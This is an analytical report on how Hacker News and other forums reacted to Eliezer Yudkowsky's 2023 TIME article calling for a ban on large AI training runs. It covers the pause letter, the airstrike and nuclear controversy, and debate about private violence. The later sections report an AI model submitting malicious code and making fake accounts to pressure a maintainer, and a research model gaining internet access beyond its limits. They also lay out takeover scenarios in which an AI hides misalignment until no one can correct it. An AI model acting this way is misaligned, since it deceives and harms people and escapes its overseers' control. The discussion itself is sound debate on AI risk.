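# How Hacker News reacted in 2023 to Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article "We Need to Shut It All Down"

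## The pause letter, the TIME article and the Hacker News threads

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asked governments to ban large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely. These runs are the computations, on thousands of chips, that produce leading AI models. Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that had appeared less than a day earlier. Users of Hacker News, the link-sharing and discussion forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued about the article in two threads with 483 comments in total. Most of the forum's readers are programmers or work in technology.

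In 2023 Yudkowsky, an American decision theorist, led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to the author's note to Yudkowsky (2023), *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he had worked on aligning artificial general intelligence since 2001, and many people regard him as a founder of the field. Alignment here means getting a machine with the full range of human abilities to pursue the goals its makers intend.

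### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* dates the letter 22 March, but the public seems to have first seen it a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) copied the text to the Effective Altruism Forum in *FLI open letter* at 04:04 on 29 March. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the release came slightly earlier than intended.

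The signers mainly wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signers also wanted longer-term measures from governments, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

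The pause letter warned of propaganda, the loss of jobs (including fulfilling ones), nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. One participant in the LessWrong thread *FLI open letter* complained that mixing such different worries watered down the problem. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. He later made nearly the same complaint, since he cared about only one of these worries.

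The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter. So did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and the heads of two AI companies, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* reported hundreds of signatories. Reuters counted more than 1,800 by 31 March.

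Some early signatures were false because the institute displayed names without checking them. The list briefly included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. The organisers removed his name and then began verifying signatures, though LessWrong users pointed out that LeCun had already heard about it. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures (The Guardian, 2023), and no laboratory had paused.

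### Who stood to gain from a pause

Much of the early hostility concerned the signers' motives. In the LessWrong discussion of the TIME article, an unnamed commenter wrote that many people on Hacker News seemed suspicious of the pause letter, which looked to them, at least on the surface, like "the losers in a race trying to gain a local political advantage". This is one outsider's impression, and this report has no comments from Hacker News's own thread on the letter to compare it with. Still, the commenter supported the letter and planned to sign it, and had no obvious reason to invent a suspicion that counted against it.

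The same suspicion appeared elsewhere. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis explained how a pause could help OpenAI's competitors. GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so a rule against training anything stronger applied mainly to OpenAI. Every other company could go on improving its products until they matched GPT-4, and Spinellis noted that many of the signers listed such companies as their affiliations. On the Straight Dope, a general discussion forum, the user who opened the thread *The Open Letter to "Pause All AI Development"* wondered whether the signers "just want to hobble the competition until they can catch up".

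Musk's history made the theory easy to believe. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018, reportedly after its leaders refused to let him take it over. His foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Reuters first called it the primary donor, then corrected the story. On 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada. The press didn't report this until mid-April, so it can't explain what people thought in March, but it makes their suspicion look less paranoid.

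But the theory is weak as an account of the signers in general. Bengio and Russell were university professors. Scott Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* that the figure of six months puzzled him until an academic friend, a long-standing sceptic of AI doom, explained why he had signed. The friend said that researchers had begun writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, only for GPT-4 to make them obsolete a few months later. They were now writing about GPT-4 and did not want to throw that work away too. That reason has nothing to do with catching up with OpenAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian six months later that he had never expected it to stop companies working towards more powerful models. If so, he was not counting on it to slow a rival down, although hindsight may have influenced what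 he said.

One version of the objection doesn't assume bad motives. A participant in LessWrong's *FLI open letter* thread argued that OpenAI's clear lead was good for safety, because a company well ahead of its rivals has room to slow down when something looks dangerous. A pause would use up six months of that lead and might leave several companies level, each with a fair hope of winning. As evidence of the lead, the participant cited Google's chatbot Bard, which they judged substantially worse than even GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. Others replied that Google had stronger, unreleased models than the one behind Bard, and that Anthropic might not be far behind OpenAI either. If they were right, the pause would have bound more than one company, which somewhat weakens both this version of the objection and the one that alleges bad motives.

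### What Yudkowsky asked for instead

The LessWrong commenter who had noticed the suspicion on Hacker News liked the TIME article partly because it did not invite the same suspicion. A permanent ban on everyone would not help any competitor that was behind.

Yudkowsky wrote that the letter's six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to remove it. The letter discussed "human-competitive" AI, but he was worried about the next stage, when AI becomes smarter than people. He expected that reaching that stage under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

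Yudkowsky used a rough calculation to argue that six months was too short. He wrote that the field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first notion of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everybody, could very reasonably take at least half as long. That would be at least thirty years, or sixty times the length of the pause the signers had requested. He added that he would back a six-month pause if somebody had a plan for survival that depended on one, but that no such plan existed.

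He also had a more personal reason. On 16 March his partner wrote to him that a child called Nina had lost a tooth on the day GPT-4's standardised test results came out, and that it was all going too fast. Yudkowsky wrote that when insiders are grieving because they think a girl may not grow up, the time for "playing political chess" over a six-month pause has passed. He had also heard that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the technology. He found this saner than anything he had heard inside the industry in twenty years, and he thought these people deserved to know everything that acting on it would require.

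He then set out that price, in this order:

1. Governments impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. They and their militaries get no exemption. If the United States goes first, it has to show China that it is not seeking an advantage.
2. They shut down all the large GPU clusters, the big groups of specialised chips on which companies train AI models, and every large training run with them.
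3. They set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years. Yudkowsky repeated at this point that governments and militaries get no exception.
4. They make immediate multinational agreements, so that the forbidden work does not simply move to another country.
5. They track every GPU sold.
6. They enforce the ban even against a country that has not joined the agreement, by airstrike on its datacenter if necessary.

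He also wanted diplomats not to present any of this as a contest between nations. He considered only one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where it could talk or plan. He said he would drop even that exemption if it complicated matters.

The third item shows how far he had moved from the letter. The signers set their limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but a laboratory can't be sure how powerful a model is until it has trained it. Computing power is easier to police because an inspector can count chips and hours before a run begins. The ceiling has to fall over time because programmers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If a new algorithm can train the same model with half the computation, regulators would have to halve the ceiling to keep blocking the same models. Tracking GPUs matters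 because a limit on computing power is hard to enforce if nobody knows who owns the chips.

The signers and Yudkowsky both wanted governments involved and large concentrations of computing power monitored, and neither would have exempted any country or company. But the signers expected training to resume once the protocols were ready, and they didn't say what should happen to a country that refused to pause.

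A reporter soon asked about the article at a White House press briefing. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All* compared a clip of the exchange to the film *Don't Look Up*.

### The two threads

Anyone with an account can submit a link to Hacker News. Other users vote for it to give it points, and submissions that quickly gain points rise to the front page. Users can also comment on the link or reply to each other. Each reply is indented under the comment it answers, so an argument between two people can run many levels deep. Votes on comments help determine which ones appear near the top, but only the person who wrote a comment can see its score.

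Around June 2025, the user chwolfe submitted the TIME article again, and the mirror site frontpage keeps a copy of the short discussion that followed. The user constantcrying wrote that Yudkowsky "has to be the best hype man for AI", while titanomachian thought Yudkowsky's opinions were not radical enough. The submission has six points, but the two comments are shown without scores, so we can't tell which one more readers liked.

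The same limit applies to the 2023 threads, whatever their size. Points don't measure agreement either, because a user who thinks an article is mad may upvote it to see others criticize it, and users who dislike a submission can't downvote it. The number of comments doesn't show how many people took part, since a few stubborn users can write dozens between them.

In another comment in the 2025 thread, gnabgib listed the earlier discussions with their points and comment counts. The first, item 35364833, had 219 points and 404 comments. The second, item 35504887, had 36 points and 79 comments.

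Neither entry has a date. TIME's page gives a time of 6:01 p.m. Eastern on 29 March, and the first thread is almost certainly no older than the article. The second thread's item number gives a rough date, because Hacker News numbers submissions and comments in one continuous sequence. *Lego Googol Machine* (2023), a feed of front-page links, lists a blog post of 29 April as item 35761457. The second thread, item 35504887, is a little over a third of the way from the first thread to that number. If users posted at a steady rate, the second thread began within a few days of 9 April.

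LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, had readers who had been arguing about his ideas for years. Its users opened a thread on the article at 23:16 UTC on 29 March, an hour and a quarter after the time on TIME's page. That thread grew to 297 comments, and the larger Hacker News thread was about a third longer. There was probably more discussion on Hacker News outside its two threads. *On Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time op-ed* (2023), a list of links dated 30 March, includes a response to the article and a piece calling the six-month moratorium "terrible". The list very likely came from Hacker News, because several entries are labelled "Show HN" or "Ask HN", which users there put on their own projects and questions.

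This report does not include the text of the 483 comments or the names of the commenters and the two submitters. The threads' scores and sizes show that the article drew a large argument in the first thread and a much smaller one in the second. They don't show how many users agreed with Yudkowsky, or whether the mention of airstrikes provoked them more than the prediction that everyone would die.

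## The airstrike sentence and Yudkowsky's clarifications

Much of the anger at the TIME article concerned two sentences near its end. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the other, he asked governments to declare openly that they considered preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

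Reporters, Twitter users and members of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum soon disagreed about what he was asking for. They took him to mean at least four different things:

- A coalition of countries should bomb a rogue datacenter with conventional weapons.
- It should do this even if the datacenter's owner might retaliate with nuclear weapons.
- It should be ready for first use, which means using nuclear weapons before an opponent has used any.
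- Private persons who believe the article should attack AI companies or the people who run them.

Yudkowsky meant the conventional strike and accepted the risk of retaliation. He rejected first use and private violence.

### The headlines

The most alarming report, Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". That would be a threat of nuclear first use, which he had not proposed.

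Vice's headline is easier to defend than the text under it. Yudkowsky did ask governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which means choosing the nuclear war if they can't prevent both. But the headline leaves out extinction. Many people would prefer a war with survivors to the death of everyone, though far fewer would prefer it to "developing advanced AI", which Vice's writer did not think would kill everyone.

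Vice also argued that the United States and China were the most likely to bomb each other's datacenters, and that doing so would start a war. The United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and the writer could not imagine Washington responding mildly to an airstrike on San Antonio. Yudkowsky hoped both countries would join the agreement, so he did not have this case in mind. If China refused to join, though, Vice's worry would be reasonable, and Yudkowsky's policy would require the coalition to go ahead anyway.

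Futurism reported only the conventional strike. The report's web address contains the words "AI expert bomb datacenters", and the text quotes the airstrike sentence without exaggerating it. The report is more accurate than Vice's about the weapons, but it doesn't mention the nuclear sentence, so its readers would not have learned how much risk Yudkowsky was prepared to accept. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics also reported that he wanted people to be prepared to blow up rogue datacenters.

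### The denial of first use

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter, and the LessWrong copy of the article includes his reply as an addendum dated 31 March. He wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign the agreement. He argued that if a country outside the agreement is building a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth, the coalition should destroy the datacenter first, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply. He was willing to risk the other country starting a nuclear exchange, but he still supported the taboo against first use. He could not imagine why anyone would use a nuclear weapon on a datacenter when a conventional one would do.

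Yudkowsky was right that neither sentence has the coalition launching a nuclear weapon. His belief that the meaning would be clear to anybody who had not been "lied-to about what it says" is less convincing. When he quoted the nuclear sentence in his own defence, he used an ellipsis in place of words that included the ranking of AI extinction above a full nuclear exchange. That ranking is the part most likely to mislead a hurried reader, because somebody who calls one catastrophe worse than another can sound ready to cause the lesser one.

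In *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 March 2023, the user titotal found the nuclear sentence vaguer than the one about airstrikes. The only interpretation that made sense to titotal was a threat to bomb datacenters in countries with nuclear weapons, and titotal offered to correct the post if this was wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed this interpretation in an addendum the next day.

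A commenter on LessWrong accepted that Yudkowsky had not endorsed nuclear strikes, but was not at all surprised that people thought he had. The commenter argued that if the danger justified risking a nuclear war, it also justified some care about how people hear talk of nuclear war, especially in cultures less direct than the American one. The commenter recalled a story by the German novelist Sten Nadolny in which a passenger must convince a stewardess as fast as possible that the pilot is about to make a fatal mistake. He realises that he has to speak slowly enough that she doesn't dismiss him as a hysteric.

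Users of Birdwatch, Twitter's scheme for adding corrections to misleading tweets, had a similar argument. On 2 April one proposed a correction pointing out that Yudkowsky "does not call for nuclear strikes" (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). Fourteen hours later another argued that no correction was needed (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). Most countries able to build such a cluster have nuclear weapons, the user wrote, so an airstrike would probably provoke a nuclear war anyway.

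That may be true, but it is an objection to the risk of retaliation, which Yudkowsky had openly accepted. The difference may not matter much to the people being bombed, but a government that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first could adopt his policy without breaking that promise.

Yudkowsky may have added another clarification later. Another LessWrong commenter complained that the forum's copy left out "the final addendum" and linked to a tweet by Yudkowsky. The tweet's ID, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 1 April, so it may have been a joke.

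### Force and law

Other critics made the simpler complaint that Yudkowsky had called for violence. He answered them in an addendum of 30 March, which began with the views of George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Orwell thought that governments used vague euphemisms to win support for brutal policies without justifying the harm they caused. Heinlein thought that unarmed citizens had no business feeling morally superior to the police officers and soldiers who carried guns to protect them.

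Yudkowsky took from both that anyone who proposes a law should admit that people who defy it will go to jail, and that somebody will shoot them if they try to escape. He likewise acknowledged that a treaty that works may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He considered threatening such measures "not very morally distinct" from carrying them out, and did not excuse himself on the grounds that a good threat never has to be carried out. He did think Orwell had a point in caring about the number of actual dead bodies.

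So he accepted this drawback and invited critics to argue that the ban wasn't worth it. But he rejected the word "violence", which in ordinary speech usually means unlawful force. People who say they oppose violence don't normally want to abolish taxes or stop anyone from punching a mugger. He gave the example of local rules that block new building. He thinks these rules are wrong, and he admits that the state ultimately enforces them with guns. But if somebody shot a city councillor for enforcing them, the killer would be misusing language by calling the councillor violent. He didn't claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is always wrong. He wrote that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery.

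A German commenter on LessWrong rejected the distinction, arguing that someone shot by police is no less dead and that, by Yudkowsky's usage, the American bombing of Vietnam might count as non-violent. The commenter thought that people who confuse the legal with the moral come to tolerate terrible things, but also argued that anyone who wants such a treaty to work must support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails, and sympathised with Yudkowsky for speaking plainly. Another user, whose disagreement was mostly about vocabulary, replied that Yudkowsky had gone out of his way to recognise the violence.

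A harder problem than vocabulary was that police enforce laws on people who live under them, while a country that never joined the agreement breaks no promise when it builds a datacenter. Yudkowsky conceded much of this on 31 March, agreeing with critics that most international agreements, including the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only their signatories. He wrote that an alliance declaring it will strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary" but would have precedents, and he named one, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Without that strike, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait.

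Osirak is a good precedent for the conventional strike, since Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor because of what it might later make possible. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the raid is a poor precedent for accepting nuclear retaliation. It is also an awkward example of lawful force, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487 as a violation of the UN Charter.

This probably would not have troubled Yudkowsky much. He had not promised that conventional treaties and diplomacy would be enough, and he did not expect any government to adopt his plan. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and now expected everyone to die. But he thought a plan like his was possible, though extraordinary, if a coalition could act against the last holdout, and impossible if every country had to sign.

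### Threatening a nuclear power

In the Effective Altruism Forum post, titotal's main objection was that the threat wouldn't work. To show this, titotal described a scenario with the roles reversed, in which Xi Jinping decides AI is about to kill everyone and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research. If it refuses, China will bomb Silicon Valley's datacenters. titotal put the chance that the United States would comply at under 1%.

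American leaders would suspect a bluff. They would also expect that giving in once would lead China to make more demands and other countries to try the same trick. They might well speed up AI research to look for a defence against nuclear weapons, and they would start hiding datacenters where bombers could not reach them. When the six months ended, China would have to either back down or risk a nuclear war. Either way, the danger from AI would be at least as large as before.

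titotal acknowledged that Yudkowsky wanted a treaty among many countries, and that a sudden threat from one country is a different thing. But a nuclear power that refused to sign and ignored other negotiations would be in the same position as the United States in the example.

The addendum of 31 March contains a partial answer, although Yudkowsky didn't address titotal by name. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China believe a large GPU cluster in Russia could annihilate them. They would then want to destroy it even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. The worst outcome would be that Russia didn't realise this, built the cluster and promised nuclear retaliation, expecting the allies to back down, and they attacked anyway. Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on this kind of uncertainty, and wanted the allies to announce well in advance what they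 would do. He thought they should do so even if they were mistaken about the danger of AI.

This only helps if Russia believes the announcement. A coalition that had already shut down its own GPU clusters would be more believable than Xi in titotal's example, since it would have made a large sacrifice for its belief. But titotal also argued that countries that frightened would have better options than bombing. They could cut off the holdout's supply of chips, restrict its internet access, impose sanctions, and spend billions or even trillions on alignment research. Yudkowsky asked governments to be willing to strike, but they could still try these options first.

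titotal also thought the policy was immoral. A small country such as Uganda might train an AI to cure a disease that was plaguing it, and foreign governments would then bomb it for breaking a treaty it had never signed. The exemption for biology that Yudkowsky was ready to drop might have covered this case.

### When a strike would save lives

titotal conceded that the proposal might make sense for Yudkowsky, who considered doom nearly certain, and wrote for readers who thought it much less likely. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. The numbers in it are assumptions for illustration and don't estimate the real risks.

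Let *p* be the chance that a suspected cluster would kill everyone if nobody attacked it, and *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this. Let *q* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *r* the share of humanity that the war would kill. Without a strike, the expected share of humanity that dies is *p*. With one, it is roughly (1 − *s*) × *p* + *q* × *r*, which is the danger that remains plus the danger that the strike adds. The strike lowers expected deaths only if

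*s* × *p* > *q* × *r*

Suppose the strike is certain to work but has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 25% of humanity. Then *q* × *r* is 2.5%, or 200 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so the strike lowers expected deaths only if *p* is above 2.5%. If the strike has only a 50% chance of working, *p* must be above 5%.

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would favour the strike even on much worse assumptions than these. If the strike had a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity, favouring it would require *p* to be above 50%, which he thought it was.

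Most of titotal's practical objections are reasons to think *s* is small. If the owner has a second cluster under a mountain, or rebuilds faster after the raid, destroying one building prevents very little. With *s* at 10% and the original figures for the war, *p* would have to be above 25%.

titotal feared that a hostile AI might deliberately start a nuclear war by spreading false evidence of hidden clusters, and compared this to the claims about weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq war. If there is only a one in four chance that a suspected cluster exists, a real one would have to be four times as dangerous to justify the same strike, so the 2.5% in the first example would become 10%.

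The calculation counts only the deaths of people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a strike at a lower *p*, because the survivors of a nuclear war could have descendants.

### Private violence and the thread of April 2026

Some critics asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to individuals. People who believe AI is about to kill everyone might be expected to attack the laboratories themselves if governments refuse to act. In Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, Mike Solana mocked the phrase "rogue datacenter" by repeating it in capitals, then compared people like Yudkowsky to opponents of abortion. Solana said he had never really believed people who called abortion murder, except for those who planted pipe bombs at clinics. If a factory down the street were killing newborn babies, he asked, why wouldn't the others plant bombs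 too? He concluded that the average doomer was "incurably moderate".

titanomachian, who found Yudkowsky not radical enough in the 2025 Hacker News thread on frontpage, complained that he wanted a plan and "not direct action against the system", and asked what Sarah Connor would do. In the film *Terminator 2* she tries to kill the engineer whose work will lead to a murderous AI, and then helps to blow up his laboratory.

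On 13 April 2026 the Hacker News user thedudeabides5 submitted an essay by Alexander Campbell called *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*. The copy of the discussion on frontpage was made about an hour later and has 71 comments. Commenters said that a man had recently tried and failed to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail.

PaulHoule agreed with the title and said he had "been saying this for years". He wrote that people who really believed Yudkowsky would be "taking direct action against a clear and present danger" instead of posting on LessWrong. He later explained that he wasn't recommending this. Like Solana, he took the lack of violence as a sign that the belief was "performative".

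Most of the replies to him were about whether violence works. jmull wrote that the attacker had accomplished nothing except to make himself look like "an extremist nut" and turn the public against his views. hax0ron3 doubted that the public would mind the death of a rich man, but agreed that killing one would be useless, arguing that even if somebody killed every leader and top engineer in the industry, governments would take over the work under military protection, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. SpicyLemonZest pointed to what Yudkowsky had achieved by talking. He had met Senator Bernie Sanders the month before, and Sanders had since proposed a national moratorium on AI datacenters.

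throwaway27448 pointed out a gap in these arguments: "Obviously, ineffective action will be counterproductive. I recommend effective action." MostlyStable's answer was that a person can coherently believe extinction is coming and still think some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. MostlyStable would rather fail and die than survive by committing such acts.

hn_throwaway_99 was suspicious of rules like this, because governments kill thousands of people while telling everyone else that violence is never the answer, and the United States itself began with political violence. This is close to what the German commenter had written on LessWrong three years earlier. kelseyfrog thought violence was the natural result when legislatures stopped responding to ordinary people. arduanika replied that AI doomers had no majority behind them in the first place, and "don't get to throw Molotovs just because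 they lose".

Yudkowsky published his own rebuttal that day, and handoflixue quoted its last paragraph in the thread. In it, Yudkowsky asked how certain you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. He answered that the degree of certainty doesn't matter, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". In the earlier calculation's terms, *s* is zero, so no value of *p* can justify the act. This is a good reply to the claim that anyone who is sure enough of doom must turn violent, but it depends on private attacks accomplishing nothing, which most of the people arguing with PaulHoule also believed.

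It's a weaker reply to arduanika, who cared less about what Yudkowsky's ideas logically imply than about what his readers might do. arduanika described them as capable engineers who lacked "common sense and normal restraints" and had absorbed a million blog posts' worth of bad philosophy. When eemax defended Yudkowsky as someone who deeply appreciated liberalism and the rule of law, arduanika answered sarcastically that apparently only Yudkowsky was allowed to decide where his ideas led. nitwit005 doubted that the ideas were to blame, writing that mentally ill people get drawn to political causes and that even the campaign for women's suffrage had some supporters who set buildings on fire.

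Yudkowsky had made nearly the opposite accusation in his addendum of 30 March 2023. He warned that critics who called a treaty "violence" might encourage terrorism, presumably because people who see no difference between law and murder have less reason to choose law.

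## The claim that everyone would die, and whether a ban could hold

Hardly anyone would bomb a datacenter to prevent an ordinary software failure, so Yudkowsky's proposal depends on his claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the TIME article he spread the case for this over several paragraphs. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. AI may become far more capable than people, and a laboratory may not notice when that happens.
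2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, or about sentient life in general.
3. A superhuman AI that doesn't care would defeat humanity and use our matter for something else.
4. Nobody would survive a failure to learn from it, so the first try has to work.
5. If somebody builds such a system under anything like present conditions, everyone will therefore most likely die.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is conditional. He gave no date, and he allowed that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI. The odds he gave depend mostly on whether the AI would care about people and, if not, whether it would win. If there is an 80% chance that it wouldn't care, and an 80% chance that an uncaring AI would kill everyone, the chance that everyone dies is 64%. That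 is enough for "most likely", but Yudkowsky also called everyone dying "the obvious thing that would happen". To reach even 95%, the two figures would have to average more than 97%.

The replies quoted below all come from Hacker News threads of 2025 and 2026 or from other forums and publications, not from the two Hacker News threads of 2023.

### Autocorrect and chess programs

In a thread on the community site MetaFilter, *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* (2023), one participant readily denied that "jumped-up autocorrect programs" would develop wills of their own, break out of their cages and take over the world. The participant wrote that they were no more likely to do so than the chess programs of the last few decades.

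Yudkowsky had also used a chess program, comparing humanity's chances against a superhuman AI to those of a ten-year-old playing Stockfish 15. Stockfish would beat the child despite having no will of its own. Yudkowsky wrote that the danger doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious, because it comes from any powerful system that searches hard for outputs that meet a complicated goal. The MetaFilter comparison's better point is that Stockfish can only move chess pieces, and in May 2023 a program that completed text seemed almost as confined.

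AI is much less confined now. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for eleven days because a research model had gained limited internet access, which the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No chess program ever did anything similar, though the institute said its incident did no harm, and neither model came close to taking over the world.

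Another MetaFilter user, Artifice_Eternity, thought the real danger was that rich and powerful people would use the technology to oppress everyone else. Thirty-four users marked the comment as a favourite. The worry is common and reasonable, but it assumes that the owners of a superhuman AI could control it. Yudkowsky called superhuman AI a technology "which can have no true owner".

In April 2026, hax0ron3 took a position between these two in the Hacker News thread about doomerism and violence on frontpage. They disagreed with Yudkowsky but thought there was "certainly a chance" that he was right, though a smaller one than he believed.

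### Whether it would care

Yudkowsky thought engineers could in principle make an AI care, but said nobody yet knew how. He called the systems of 2023 "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" because their makers could not work out what went on inside them. He said OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind had no plan at all. The difficulty with OpenAI's plan is that people would have to trust that AI before anyone knew how to make AI trustworthy.

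Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, explained the problem at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them and enjoy those too. The taste for sweetness served its purpose only until people had the technology to separate sweetness from energy. Soares and Yudkowsky expect something similar from AI. Training rewards a model for behaving well, so the model acquires drives that produce good behaviour in training, but those drives produce different behaviour once it is powerful enough to have new options.

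Three founders of the AI company Mechanize replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025) that nothing anyone can observe before the catastrophe would count against the theory. They complained that its supporters treat bad behavior by today's models as confirmation and explain away good behavior by saying the models aren't powerful enough yet.

The complaint is partly fair. A forecast can be true even if nobody can test it in advance, but people normally believe such forecasts because the theory behind them has done well on smaller cases. Engineers who have tested a lot of steel can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried. Soares and Yudkowsky have no such record with superhuman minds, and neither do the people who expect things to go well.

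The closest thing to a test so far is a review that the evaluation group METR published in October 2026, and it doesn't settle the matter. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Yudkowsky would have predicted roughly this result. It also fits the pattern that the Mechanize founders objected to, in which one model's harmlessness is no evidence about the next model.

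### Whether it could kill everyone

Yudkowsky tried to explain how an AI that starts out as software could kill people. Some laboratories make proteins to order for customers who email them a DNA sequence. An AI on the internet could place such orders and use the products to build artificial life forms, or go straight to molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that assemble things from individual molecules. After that it would no longer need people to do physical work for it. He asked readers to imagine an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people and is at first confined to computers.

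boothby offered what they called "cold comfort" in the April 2026 thread. AI would not commit genocide, boothby wrote, until it could plausibly automate everything from mining raw materials to building computers and power stations. An AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon switch itself off.

This is a good reason to think that an AI that wants to go on existing would not kill everyone early on. It doesn't rule out a later massacre, since companies are trying to automate mines, factories and power stations anyway, and a patient AI could wait for them to finish. How long it would have to wait depends on whether molecular manufacturing of the kind Yudkowsky described is possible. If it is, an AI could skip most of boothby's list. Yudkowsky mentioned this in half a sentence of the article and did not argue for it, although his whole conclusion depends on it.

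The security expert Bruce Schneier took physical danger from AI seriously but did not accept the rest of Yudkowsky's argument. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that catastrophic risk from AI and robotics is worth worrying about because these systems affect the world directly and are vulnerable to class breaks, which are flaws that let an attacker into every system of the same type at once. For example, someone who can hijack one car can hijack all cars of that model. A disaster like this could kill a great many people, but it would not require superhuman AI and would leave survivors.

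### Whether there would be a warning

Schneier also argued against the idea that humanity gets only one try. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected "arrogant unpleasant machines" first, then quite annoying ones, then really grumpy ones, and only later intelligent and belligerent ones. Schneier concluded that people would see any new security risk coming long before it arrived. He had just signed a group statement about AI risk, and wrote that he should learn not to do that.

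By the end of 2026, Brooks looks right about the annoying machines. The model that made fake accounts to bully a programmer is a fair example, and OpenAI did stop training when a model got onto the internet, but only for eleven days. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years, so on his view a warning would have to come very early or make people stop for a very long time.

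Fixing the grumpy machine might not help with the belligerent one. Engineers learn from failures when the next system resembles the last, but Yudkowsky worries that a much stronger AI would differ in one respect. People can catch and correct a weaker AI that misbehaves, while a much stronger one might behave well until nobody could correct it. He added that getting anything right on the "first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask in any science, and that if people held AI research even to the standards they apply to a road bridge, they would shut it down tomorrow.

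### Attacks on the author

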